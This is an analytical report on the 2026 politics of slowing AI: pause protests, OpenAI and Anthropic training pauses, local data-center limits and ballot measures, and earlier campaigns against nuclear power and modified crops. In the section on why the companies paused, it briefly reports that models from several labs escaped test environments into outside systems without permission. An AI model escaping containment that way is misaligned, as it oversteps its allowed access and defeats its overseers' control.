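The new Congress will include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator who helped write that state's AI law. Casar wants the House majority to make AI a top priority. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, was considering investigations and joked that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

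The election made it much easier for Congress to investigate AI companies but only slightly easier to pass laws regulating them, so investigations are more likely. A committee chair can issue subpoenas without Republican help, but a law regulating AI would need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out. It would also need the signature of a president who opposes most such laws, or enough votes to override his veto.

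### How many people marched

Two people attended Pause AI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, the group's director, Joseph Miller, recalled in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). By February 2026, the London march had more than 300. *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) reports that "hundreds" walked from near the BBC to Downing Street on November 21. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* gives no more precise figure, so it's unclear whether turnout grew between the two marches.

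Foot reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up with Pause AI UK within days. Even if only 20,000 signed up and almost a thousand people marched in November, at most one in twenty of the new supporters took part. People who join an online campaign after a frightening news story probably behave like the survey participants who intended to sign a petition but mostly didn't.

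The Hindustan Times counted over 200 people at the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in July. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office during Irreplaceable's national walkout on October 20, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

Sources differ on how widely that walkout spread:

- KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses.
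- UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, relaying the broadcaster France 24, said more than 50 cities.
- WTXL said organizers expected more than 50 locations to take part.

The difference might arise because two campuses in one city count as two locations. The size of the crowds matters more. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one New York college. If 24 to 60 people turned up at each of 50 sites, the national total would be between 1,200 and 3,000. This rough guess, based on only two sites, suggests that the movement is widespread but still very small, far short of the million people in Central Park that Irreplaceable describes.

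Small protests can matter if the right people notice them. An OpenAI employee who walks past two dozen protesters on the way into work may think about them more than a senator would about a thousand protesters in another state.

### Why the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic have between them announced at least four pauses or delays since August 2026:

- In August, OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. This was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and it was meant to prepare the models for release. The company also held back its largest planned run of this kind until August 28.
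- Anthropic, in a post at the end of August, said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
- In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models.
- On November 30, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

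Anthropic's delay looks like a small version of the 2023 demand, lasting six weeks instead of six months and applying to one company instead of all of them. But it lets a lot of development continue. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research would continue and make up some of the lost time. The company had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. These moves may slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay does, if the engineers stay in their new jobs.

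These pauses have three main possible causes. One is the companies' own security incidents. During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments and into outside systems without permission. A company in that position has good reasons to stop and fix the problem, including lawsuits and worried customers, whether or not anyone is protesting.

OpenAI's explanation supports this. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said that its September pause followed a further incident and weakened its competitive position. The choice of what to pause also supports this. In August both companies paused particular kinds of training or testing, as an engineer would after a fault. A company trying to satisfy PauseAI would have paused its largest training runs, and only OpenAI held one of those back.

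Incidents explain Anthropic's November delay less well. Amodei said that no security incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted it, and that he wanted more time to improve the next model's security and alignment (how well it follows human intentions). Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, so it had an interest in reassuring investors, but a false denial would have put it in serious legal trouble. Amodei is probably right about the immediate cause, though the summer's incidents would have given any company reason to spend more on security.

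Staff pressure is the second possible explanation. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked for tools to pace AI research. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and within days the leaders of the main companies were saying that development should slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) described the leaders' agreement as coming after his resignation.

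However, the companies had already started talking. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The talks would then have begun around August, after the July incident and the employees' statement but before Coxon resigned. His resignation might have pushed executives to speak publicly, but it can't have started the talks or caused the August pauses.

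The best evidence that employees can change an executive's mind is NDTV Profit's report that Brockman abandoned a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after "massive pushback" from OpenAI's staff over the defeat of Bores. Management has to listen to researchers because AI companies compete fiercely for them and they can often find another job quickly. But giving up a donation is much easier than giving up months of training, and no similar account has emerged of employees forcing a pause.

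The outside campaigns are the third possible cause of the pauses. When the companies explained their pauses, they cited incidents, security and alignment but did not mention protesters. This isn't decisive, since executives rarely want to admit that demonstrators changed their plans. But the order of events also counts against a large direct effect. Miller told Foot that everything had changed for Pause AI UK "suddenly last week", when Coxon spoke out. The surge in support therefore came after the August pauses and seems to have had some of the same causes.

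In February 2026, when campaigners were already marching but the summer's incidents had not yet happened, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. By September, after several incidents, companies were pausing. The incidents seem to be the more important difference, since the campaigns alone had not been enough to make Anthropic keep its pledge. But too much else changed in those months for this to be a clean test, including the size of the protests and the abilities of the models.

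This comparison would miss two effects the campaigns may have had. Employees read open letters and know people who sign them. Campaigners have made a pause a familiar idea since 2023, and some employees who now support a ban may have first taken the idea seriously because of them. A company might also prefer to pause voluntarily while Congress is considering something harsher. Researchers could test the first possibility by asking employees what changed their minds and when. Testing the second would require records of internal discussions, which nobody outside the companies has.

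Incidents appear to have caused OpenAI's pauses and probably Anthropic's August pause. Staff pressure made it harder for executives to carry on as before, and outside campaigns contributed mainly through employees and politicians. For Anthropic's November delay, the record doesn't strongly favor incidents, staff pressure or outside campaigns as the explanation.

The pauses have not yet been shown to reduce harm. OpenAI's two-week pause in August did not prevent the incident in September, although the new safeguards may have prevented others. A pause by one company also does not remove the incentive to race. Huamani and Chan listed global competition, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Altman and Brockman, in an essay published hours after Amodei's, called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose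 out to faster ones.

Amodei wants to put such standards into federal law, with compulsory testing and a regulator that could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous. His proposal resembles the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 and falls well short of what Sanders and Casar want. Anthropic would gain commercially if rivals had to bear expenses it had already accepted, but this doesn't make the proposal wrong. Amodei has also said that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January. An extension would hurt Anthropic more than the original six weeks, especially if its competitors kept training, so his decision in January will be a better test of how much the company is willing to give up.

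## What has followed the campaigns against data centers

Opponents of data centers have won binding limits, unlike campaigners against frontier training. By early December 2026, New York had halted large new sites for up to a year, dozens of towns had voted for restrictions, and developers had abandoned some very expensive projects. It is less clear whether any of this slows AI development.

One big advantage of these campaigns is that the harms are nearby and visible, so people can object to them without having an opinion about superintelligence. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) lists complaints about noise, pollution, power, water and secret negotiations. Residents near a data center that Meta is building in Louisiana have complained of brown tap water, and many now drink only bottled water.

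The other advantage is that local officials already control what developers need. A large site usually requires rezoning and building permits, and often a tax break. In many towns, residents can also collect signatures to put the matter to a vote.

Many people who use these powers aren't trying to stop AI. Ben Blomgren won a council seat in Farmington, Minnesota, after opposing a data center planned about 1,000 feet from his home. In La Nación's *Voter turnout spiked in Minnesota communities linked to hyperscale data centers*, he said he objected to its scale and that people who would accept a gas station next door might not accept a refinery.

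### From county boards to governors

Counties and cities acted first, often by pausing new projects while officials wrote zoning rules. State legislators then tried to do the same statewide. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that lawmakers in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict new data centers.

Maine nearly became the first state to pause construction of large data centers. In April 2026 its legislature approved an 18-month moratorium on new sites above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because lawmakers wouldn't exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. The state still ended its tax incentives for data centers and set up a council to recommend rules. Losing a tax break permanently could matter more to a developer choosing between states than an 18-month wait.

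On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order halting new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. The halt lasts up to a year, according to Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Hochul also wants large developers to contribute to grid upgrades. She has promoted the use of AI in state government, so her order is better evidence of concern about electricity than of support for an AI pause.

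Other opponents turned to ballot measures. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require a referendum before the city could create large tax-incentive districts. Local officials had already approved a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, Bisnow reported, so the new rule applied to future projects. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, presents ballot measures as a response to Maine's veto. The veto may have encouraged some campaigns, but opponents in Wilmington, Ohio, had already filed their petition in March, before the veto.

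### What voters decided in November

Sources disagree about how many data-center measures were on local ballots on November 3. National Law Review (2026) counted 41 in ten states, with voters favoring new limits or requirements in 40 of the measures. This is probably the best figure, because Ballotpedia (2026), which specializes in tracking ballot measures, published a matching count of at least 41 two weeks earlier.

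*Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports Ballotpedia's finding that voters decided 47 measures over the whole of 2026 and favored limits in 46. Six of the 47 votes took place before November, which leaves 41 from November onward.

The figure of 45 comes from a Redbud Consulting analysis in The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Redbud may have counted some questions separately that others grouped together. In April, for example, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed Wilmington's four questions about rezoning four pieces of land as a single referendum. Counting them separately would explain three of the four extra measures.

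Several outlets described the results as a wave of bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) announced in its headline that all ten states had voted for bans, although the article identified only "at least six localities" that had banned construction. Ohio, which had more measures than any other state, shows how much they varied. This table groups the 18 communities in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) by what their voters chose:

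| Result | Communities |
|---|---|
| Cap of 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury, Trenton |
| Cap of 7.5 megawatts | Urbana |
| Ban with no stated size limit | Granville, Hubbard, Upper Sandusky |
| Citywide vote on large projects | Grove City |
| Zoning review | Monroe Township, Sprigg |
| Conditions on tax incentives, and noise rules | Perry |
| Rejection of a rezoning, agreement or proposed ordinance | Ashville, Monroeville (advisory), Wilmington |

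Some of the apparent bans may be caps. Evans (2026), in *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*, counted nine communities whose measures followed a proposed statewide limit of 25 megawatts, two more than the table shows.

A 25-megawatt cap limits a data center to roughly the electricity used by 20,000 American homes. Trenton's cap blocks a plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon site, forty times the limit, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). These caps leave room for ordinary data centers, including most of the internet's older infrastructure, but exclude large AI campuses and nearly anything else a company would build to train a frontier model.

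Critics have questioned whether the 25-megawatt cap has a clear technical basis, according to National Law Review. The reason for choosing it may be mostly legal. Susan Beehler, who organized a petition for the same cap in Mandan, North Dakota, said her group had looked for limits that other towns had adopted without a big legal challenge (Prairie Public, *Mandan group wants data centers limited to 25 megawatts of power use*, 2026).

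Measures elsewhere ranged from 180-day pauses to a ten-year ban in Kansas on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse the Kansas ban.

### Sunbury, and the projects already under way

The opponents' win in Sunbury, Ohio, was fairly typical. Amazon had proposed a $2 billion data center there, and 79 percent of voters approved a 25-megawatt cap. Amazon said it was "disappointed with the result", according to Hafeez in *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers*. A $3 billion campus under construction in North Dakota will use 280 megawatts. At a similar ratio of cost to power, Amazon's project would need nearly 190 megawatts, more than seven times Sunbury's cap.

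Projects that already have permits are harder to stop. WVXU expects most to continue, because a developer can acquire *vested rights*, which let it finish a project under the rules that applied before a new restriction. In Trenton, the property company Prologis is building a 250-megawatt site and says the vote doesn't affect the project. Nick Owens, a lawyer who helped with the campaign, said in WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* that Prologis might not have secured those rights, because it had done only site work. Ohio's courts haven't settled when the developer of a project this large acquires them.

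Blocking a project late can also be expensive. Urbana changed its zoning code and adopted a moratorium after the developer Thor Equities submitted a site plan, and Thor sued. The city could owe more than $100 million in damages, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). Thor has offered to pay Urbana $50 million if the company is allowed to build. The council was still postponing a decision on the offer when voters approved a 7.5-megawatt cap and removed the mayor on the same day.

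### Harwood and Clarksville

Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, was the only place where the industry's side won in November. The measure there would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Voters rejected it 325 to 105.

Applied Digital was already building the $3 billion campus at the edge of town. Residents got about three weeks' notice before construction began, and the mayor, Blake Hankey, had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company. Hankey told Business Insider that he had to act quickly on the project or nearby Fargo would have won it, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*.

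The vote is weak evidence that Harwood wanted a data center. The measure wouldn't have affected the existing project, and Hankey himself said it wasn't a referendum on data centers. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, complained that the town had described it so badly on the ballot that "even I would've voted no". Voters also had a financial reason to be cautious. A councilman worried that Applied Digital might respond by taking its site out of the town, which would then lose the tax revenue. Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026) reports that Hankey expects $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, or about $1,750 per resident.

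The industry won again on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, where about 65 percent of roughly 1,000 voters agreed to let the city issue bonds for a $6.6 billion Serverfarm project. Serverfarm has to repay the bonds and receives a 65 percent property-tax reduction for 30 years. Debra Hobbs, who helped force the vote, believed that the company's local spending, including a $150,000 donation to the schools, had won people over (Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026)). That may have helped, but Trenton's voters had also heard promises of money for schools, and 80 percent of them still chose a cap. Voters in North Dakota were due to decide another measure on December 15.

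The November results probably mattered beyond these towns. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined two issues, and we can't tell from the figure which side those voters were on, but politicians are likely to notice it anyway. The governors-elect of Ohio and Texas, Amy Acton and Gina Hinojosa, have both supported statewide moratoriums until their states adopt stricter rules.

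### How much building the opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch publishes the best-known totals of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed:

| Period | Value of projects | Further details |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | $64 billion | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
| April to June 2025 | $98 billion | 20 projects in 11 states |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | Includes the $98 billion above |
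| January to March 2026 | About $130 billion | At least 75 projects |

The first total comes from Exponent (2025), the second from Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash*, and the third from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). The newest total comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026).

These figures don't measure how much construction the country has lost. A delayed project may still open, and a blocked one may be built in another county. In the first total, delays accounted for almost three-quarters of the value. The later totals combine delayed and blocked projects, so a six-month delay to a $5 billion campus can add as much as its cancellation. Opposition may also be only one reason a project stalls, since developers sometimes can't get electricity or financing.

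Data Center Watch has a commercial interest in the subject. It belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm, sells its reports, and invites readers of its newsletter to "stay ahead of growing political risks for data centers". Developers have more reason to buy its reports when the risk looks large. The figures may still be right, but a public list of projects would let other researchers check them.

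The growth is probably real, even if the dollar values are unreliable. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. Introl, a company in the data-center business, counted 25 canceled projects in 2025, compared with six in 2024 and two in 2023. Cancellations are a stricter measure than delays, but developers also proposed many more projects in those years, which may explain part of the increase.

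In Prince William County, Virginia, residents and a battlefield-preservation group sued over zoning changes for a multibillion-dollar development. A state appeals court ruled against the county in March 2026, and the two companies involved gave up, according to the University of Florida. The county had spent more than $1.7 million defending the project. In Minnesota, by contrast, La Nación found that projects "mostly inched forward" despite loud opposition unless a court slowed them down.

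### What towns give up and what they save

Towns that refuse a data center mainly give up tax revenue and jobs. The revenue can be very large for a small place like Harwood. Trenton told residents that its projects would bring millions of dollars for schools and pay for a year without the city's general-fund property tax and 30 percent off YMCA memberships. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation put past and future data-center investment in the state at $40 billion through 2030. But investment is a poor measure of what Ohioans gain, because much of the money pays for chips and other equipment made elsewhere.

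These projects create few permanent jobs for their size. Supporters of the Clarksville project expect a little over 200, or about $33 million of investment per job. A utility executive said that a 180-megawatt site near Ellendale, North Dakota, had created 20 to 30 (Prairie Public, *MDU representative talks data centers and power demands*, 2024). Construction employs far more people, but only for a year or two. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's legislative auditors, estimates that a typical data center needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it opens.

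The effect on electricity bills is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the region has power to spare, as Ellendale did. The local utility, MDU, said its other customers had saved about $70 each in 2024 and might save $200 a year once the site expanded, according to Prairie Public's *More power to a data center could mean more savings* (2025). MDU has an interest in presenting its large customer favorably, but its claim makes sense, because a big new customer can help pay for power lines and plants that already exist.

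When a utility has to build new generation to serve a data center, other customers will pay the added cost unless the data center does. Basin Electric, a cooperative that supplies nine states, says its existing generation costs about $800 per kilowatt, while a new gas plant will cost $2,700 (Tri-State Livestock News' *Dakotas discuss data centers*). Basin now makes large users help finance the generation they need, which protects other customers without a moratorium.

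Independent studies support both halves of this explanation. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. But the independent market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of twelve other states, estimated that current and expected data centers added about $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving power-plant capacity for 2025–26. The Virginia auditors thought growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

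A local limit may therefore do little to lower residents' power bills. If Sunbury turns Amazon away and the company builds elsewhere on the PJM grid, Sunbury's residents lose the tax revenue and still share some of the higher power costs. They do avoid the noise and the demand on local water, though the water benefit varies greatly with the data center. The Virginia auditors found that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more.

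### Whether limits slow AI or move it

Harwood is a small example of displacement. Applied Digital had first considered Fargo, ten miles away, but objected to the city's building and franchise fees. If fees were enough to move a $3 billion project, a moratorium could presumably move one too. Some campaigners would be satisfied with that. Beehler said she hoped the developers in Mandan would "move on to another area".

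Local limits on data centers can push AI training elsewhere more easily than any other part of the business, which should discourage people who want to pause AI. A company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power, whereas data centers that serve users sometimes need to be near them. Limits could also help companies that already have sites. National Law Review mentions early market commentary that existing data centers are becoming more valuable because new ones will be harder to build.

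Developers have a harder time moving a project elsewhere as more places refuse data centers. A developer that loses in one Ohio town can try the next, but a statewide ban would force it to find another state with enough land and electricity. Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of the local measures, hopes to get a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts onto the state ballot in 2027. Even delays of a year or two could matter to a company racing its competitors. Nobody has yet shown that the American limits have reduced the total computing power available for AI.

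An older halt in Singapore gives some idea of what to expect. The government paused new data centers in 2019, when existing ones used around 7 percent of the country's electricity, and began to lift the pause in 2022. It then made developers compete on energy efficiency and economic value, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants. A year later it announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more.

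Meanwhile, developers built rapidly in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water. Johor also had cheaper land and power, so some of them would have gone there anyway. The pause gave Singapore more control over what companies built there, but it probably didn't reduce building in the region by much. Johor's officials have since rejected some projects.

After Ireland's energy regulator tightened its rules in late 2021, the grid operator largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin, though there was never a formal ban, and didn't expect to resume until about 2028. But data centers with existing contracts kept growing, and their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024. In December 2025 the regulator began allowing new sites to connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. Data centers take years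 to build, so the change's effect isn't clear yet.

Ohio's limits look more like Dublin's than Singapore's, because the state has a long queue of projects. WVXU counts more than 200 data centers planned or under construction, and most of those with permits will go ahead. Even if Ohioans approve a statewide ban in 2027, the state could keep adding computing power for several years.

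## Earlier campaigns against nuclear power, modified crops and supersonic airliners

Ohio's newest limits on data centers are only a month old, so it is too early to know whether they will last. The effects of earlier campaigns against civil technologies can be traced over decades. Opponents of nuclear power, genetically modified crops and supersonic airliners all won binding restrictions in some of the countries where they campaigned, but governments have begun to loosen many of those restrictions since 2025.

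Case histories are good at showing the order of events and who made the decisions. They can't show how often campaigns succeed, since people still write about these three campaigns partly because the campaigners won something. Campaigns against mobile-phone masts, which hardly slowed the spread of mobile phones, get much less attention.

### Why similar protests got different results

In the 1970s, anti-nuclear groups in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany made much the same demands, to stop building reactors and eventually close existing plants, but their results differed a great deal. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, argued that this was largely because their political systems gave them different opportunities.

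He looked at how easily outsiders could get their demands into politics, for instance through small parties, a strong parliament or official consultations. He also looked at how well a government could carry out a policy once it had one, which is easier for a centralized state that controls the industry and rarely loses in court. Each of his four countries had a different combination:

| Country | Could outsiders get a hearing? | Could the government carry out its plans? | Expected result |
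|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Lobbying, and a real change in policy |
| United States | Yes | Not easily | Lobbying and lawsuits, new procedures, stalemate over policy |
| France | No | Yes | Confrontation, and few concessions |
| West Germany | No | Not easily | Confrontation, stalemate, and pressure to change the political system |

Events up to the mid-1980s mostly followed this pattern. In Sweden, a party opposed to nuclear power led the government from 1976, and after a referendum in 1980 parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010, though it let the utilities finish building all twelve first. In France, police and protesters fought at the site of the Creys-Malville reactor in 1977 and a protester died, but the state-owned utility kept building. American and German opponents often went to court. Kitschelt pointed out that no appeals court in either country had permanently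 revoked a reactor's license, so the lawsuits mainly caused delays.

West German activists who couldn't get a hearing also helped to found a party, the Greens, who entered parliament in 1983. The Greens joined the national government in 1998 and negotiated a nuclear phase-out with the utilities two years later. Germany, where Kitschelt saw a stalemate, eventually closed all its reactors, while Sweden, where opponents won early, dropped its phase-out in 2010. Sweden now plans to build the equivalent of up to ten large reactors by 2045, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Konec „klimatického fundamentalismu“. Klíčová země se vrací k jádru*. Political openings may therefore explain early victories better than final outcomes.

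With one country per combination, it is also hard to rule out other explanations. One is dependence on imported energy, since a country without oil or gas has more to lose by giving up reactors. But Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* notes that Germany imported 58 percent of its energy and France 75 percent, yet their nuclear debates went very differently. Kitschelt considered a related theory, that governments protect nuclear power when they have no strong oil companies. This fits France, but Sweden and West Germany also had weak energy industries and still retreated from nuclear power.

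Felix Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, complained that nearly every comparison of anti-nuclear movements used some or all of the same four countries. He studied 18, measuring the gap between each country's planned and actual nuclear capacity. He concluded that earlier researchers had overstated the importance of political structures because they left out public opinion and conflict among elites. The movement's goal also mattered, because preventing a first reactor, as in Denmark or Ireland, was easier than making a country abandon reactors it had already paid for.

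### Zwentendorf, and Germany's exit

Austria finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, but abandoned it after a referendum in 1978. Supporters wanted the electricity and didn't want to waste the investment, while opponents talked about accidents, earthquakes and radioactive waste. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky expected to win the referendum and hinted that he might resign if he lost. On November 5, voters rejected starting the plant by a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes, with 50.5 percent against.

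Some conservatives probably voted no to get rid of Kreisky, but he stayed in office and easily won the next election. He never started the reactor. Parliament banned nuclear generation within weeks of the vote, and the ban is now part of the constitution. Austria still uses some electricity from its neighbors' reactors.

In Germany the decision took much longer and changed direction twice. The Greens and Social Democrats wrote the phase-out into law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives in late 2010, but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. It closed eight reactors and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

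### Did protest stop the reactors, or did costs and accidents?

Some scholars doubt that protest caused the cuts in nuclear programs, as Kolb acknowledges. Their case is strongest for the United States. American utilities had ordered reactors on the assumption that electricity demand would keep doubling about every ten years. After the oil shock of 1973, demand grew much more slowly and interest rates rose. Utilities had little reason to finish plants whose power they didn't need, even without protests. They eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, many of them before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

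The effects of protest and cost are hard to separate, though. A utility pays interest on a half-built reactor, so a year of hearings can add a great deal to its cost. The owners of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 protesters in 1977, finished only one of two planned reactors, and the main owner went bankrupt in 1988. Opponents had delayed the project, but so had management problems and lack of money.

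Austria's Zwentendorf plant is probably the clearest example of campaigners and voters stopping a reactor that would otherwise have run. The government had already paid for its construction, so building costs gave voters no reason to reject it. They also voted almost five months before the Three Mile Island accident, so that could not have influenced them.

Accidents had more effect elsewhere, but the same accident had different effects in different countries. After Chernobyl in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power, while France went on building reactors. After Fukushima, Germany closed reactors, while Britain continued to plan new ones. German opponents could draw on a large party, an earlier phase-out law and decades of organizing. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study of Western Europe, concludes that neither a critical public nor large protests are enough to change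 policy.

So economics probably did most of the work in the United States, while in Germany the accident gave a well-organized movement its opportunity.

### Countries that changed their minds

On September 23, 2026, Italy's Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. The Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that support is strongest among younger people, who don't remember Chernobyl. The government argued that safer technology had made the 1987 referendum obsolete, according to The Straits Times' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni’s plan to restart nuclear power*. In one poll, 51 percent of Italians supported a restart, but most didn't want a plant near their homes.

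Other governments have been moving in the same direction. Aktuálně.cz reports that Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025 and that Denmark and Ireland have taken the first legislative steps toward ending their bans. The Swiss parliament voted in June 2026 to allow new plants (Swissinfo, *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power*, 2026), but voters will make the final decision (News.at, *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf*, 2026).

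Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum on November 28, 2026, 62 percent of voters supported using nuclear power and ending the "nuclear-free homeland" policy (Eurasia Review, *Taiwan Votes In Favor Of Return To Nuclear Energy*, 2026). An earlier referendum on restarting one plant had won 74 percent but failed because too few people voted. Business Standard's *Taiwan votes to end nuclear-free policy, opening door to nuclear power use* (2026) quotes a political scientist who saw hardly any discussion of the question during the campaign and thought the opposition party was using it to increase turnout.

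Spain froze construction of new reactors in 1984 and planned to close its seven reactors between 2027 and 2035. Freedom Bunker's *Spain Elects Pro-Reactor Government As Taiwan Ditches ‘Nuclear-Free Homeland’* (2026), openly scornful of phase-outs, reports that the parties that won November's election want to keep the reactors running. The outgoing Socialist government had already extended the life of one plant to 2030.

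The trade-off over nuclear power looks different from how it did in the 1970s, as governments now talk about war, imported gas, climate targets and electricity for data centers. In Taiwan, the opposition said the semiconductor and AI industries needed the power. The AI boom is therefore helping to undo one of the best-known restrictions on nuclear power.

So far these governments have mostly changed what they allow. Italy's law doesn't authorize any reactors, and Taiwan's vote doesn't restart any. A phase-out can last for decades after voters stop wanting it. A country that still has working reactors can decide fairly quickly to keep them open, but Italy closed its own more than thirty years ago and would have to start again with designs that companies have hardly built yet.

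### Modified crops in Europe

European campaigners wanted governments to stop approving genetically modified crops, or at least to make companies label the food. Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) reports that critics and some newspapers called it "Frankenfood". Campaigners warned about allergies, antibiotic resistance and modified genes spreading to other plants. They also argued that farmers would come to depend on a few seed companies.

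The companies replied that the crops would raise yields and reduce the need for pesticides. But the first modified crops survived weedkiller or killed insects, so most of the visible gains went to farmers and the companies. European shoppers could refuse them without noticing any loss, which made the trade-off much easier for campaigners to present than if people had already been using the product every day.

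The European Union stopped approving new modified crops after October 1998 without passing a moratorium, so the halt is called a *de facto* moratorium. In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) announced that they would block approvals until there were rules on labeling and tracing, and together they had enough votes to do so. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a modified sweet corn under new labeling rules.

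An unrelated scandal greatly helped campaigners against modified crops. In 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of saying that beef was safe. After that, people trusted official assurances about food much less. British supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own products in 1998 and 1999, which they could do much faster than a government could write a law.

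The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had broken trade rules by delaying approvals, and that bans in six member countries lacked proper risk assessments. The panel didn't rule on whether modified food was safe or whether the EU could require approval. The moratorium had ended two years earlier, and winning the case did little for the complainants' seed companies. A 2015 EU law let national governments ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did. For years, the only modified crop that European farmers grew commercially was one type of maize, mainly in Spain.

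Farmers outside Europe planted modified crops on under 2 million hectares in 1996 and roughly 190 million in 2019, mostly in North and South America and India. The campaign kept the crops out of most European fields, but they still enter the European food supply through large imports of modified soy for animal feed.

It did have some influence abroad. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a modified wheat, partly because farmers in North America feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Modified and ordinary wheat are difficult to keep apart in ships and silos, so foreign buyers could affect what Americans planted.

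### Gene editing and the 2026 rules

Newer gene-editing techniques can change a plant's existing genes without adding any from another species. The best known, CRISPR, dates from 2012, long after Europe wrote its rules on modified crops. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that those rules also covered gene-edited plants, so the campaign against modified crops ended up restricting a technology that didn't exist when it began.

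The EU loosened the rules in June 2026. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, describe a new law with two categories:

- Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Regulators will treat them much like ordinary crops.
- Category 2 is for other gene-edited plants, including those with more than 20 changes, and keeps most of the old system of risk assessment and approval.

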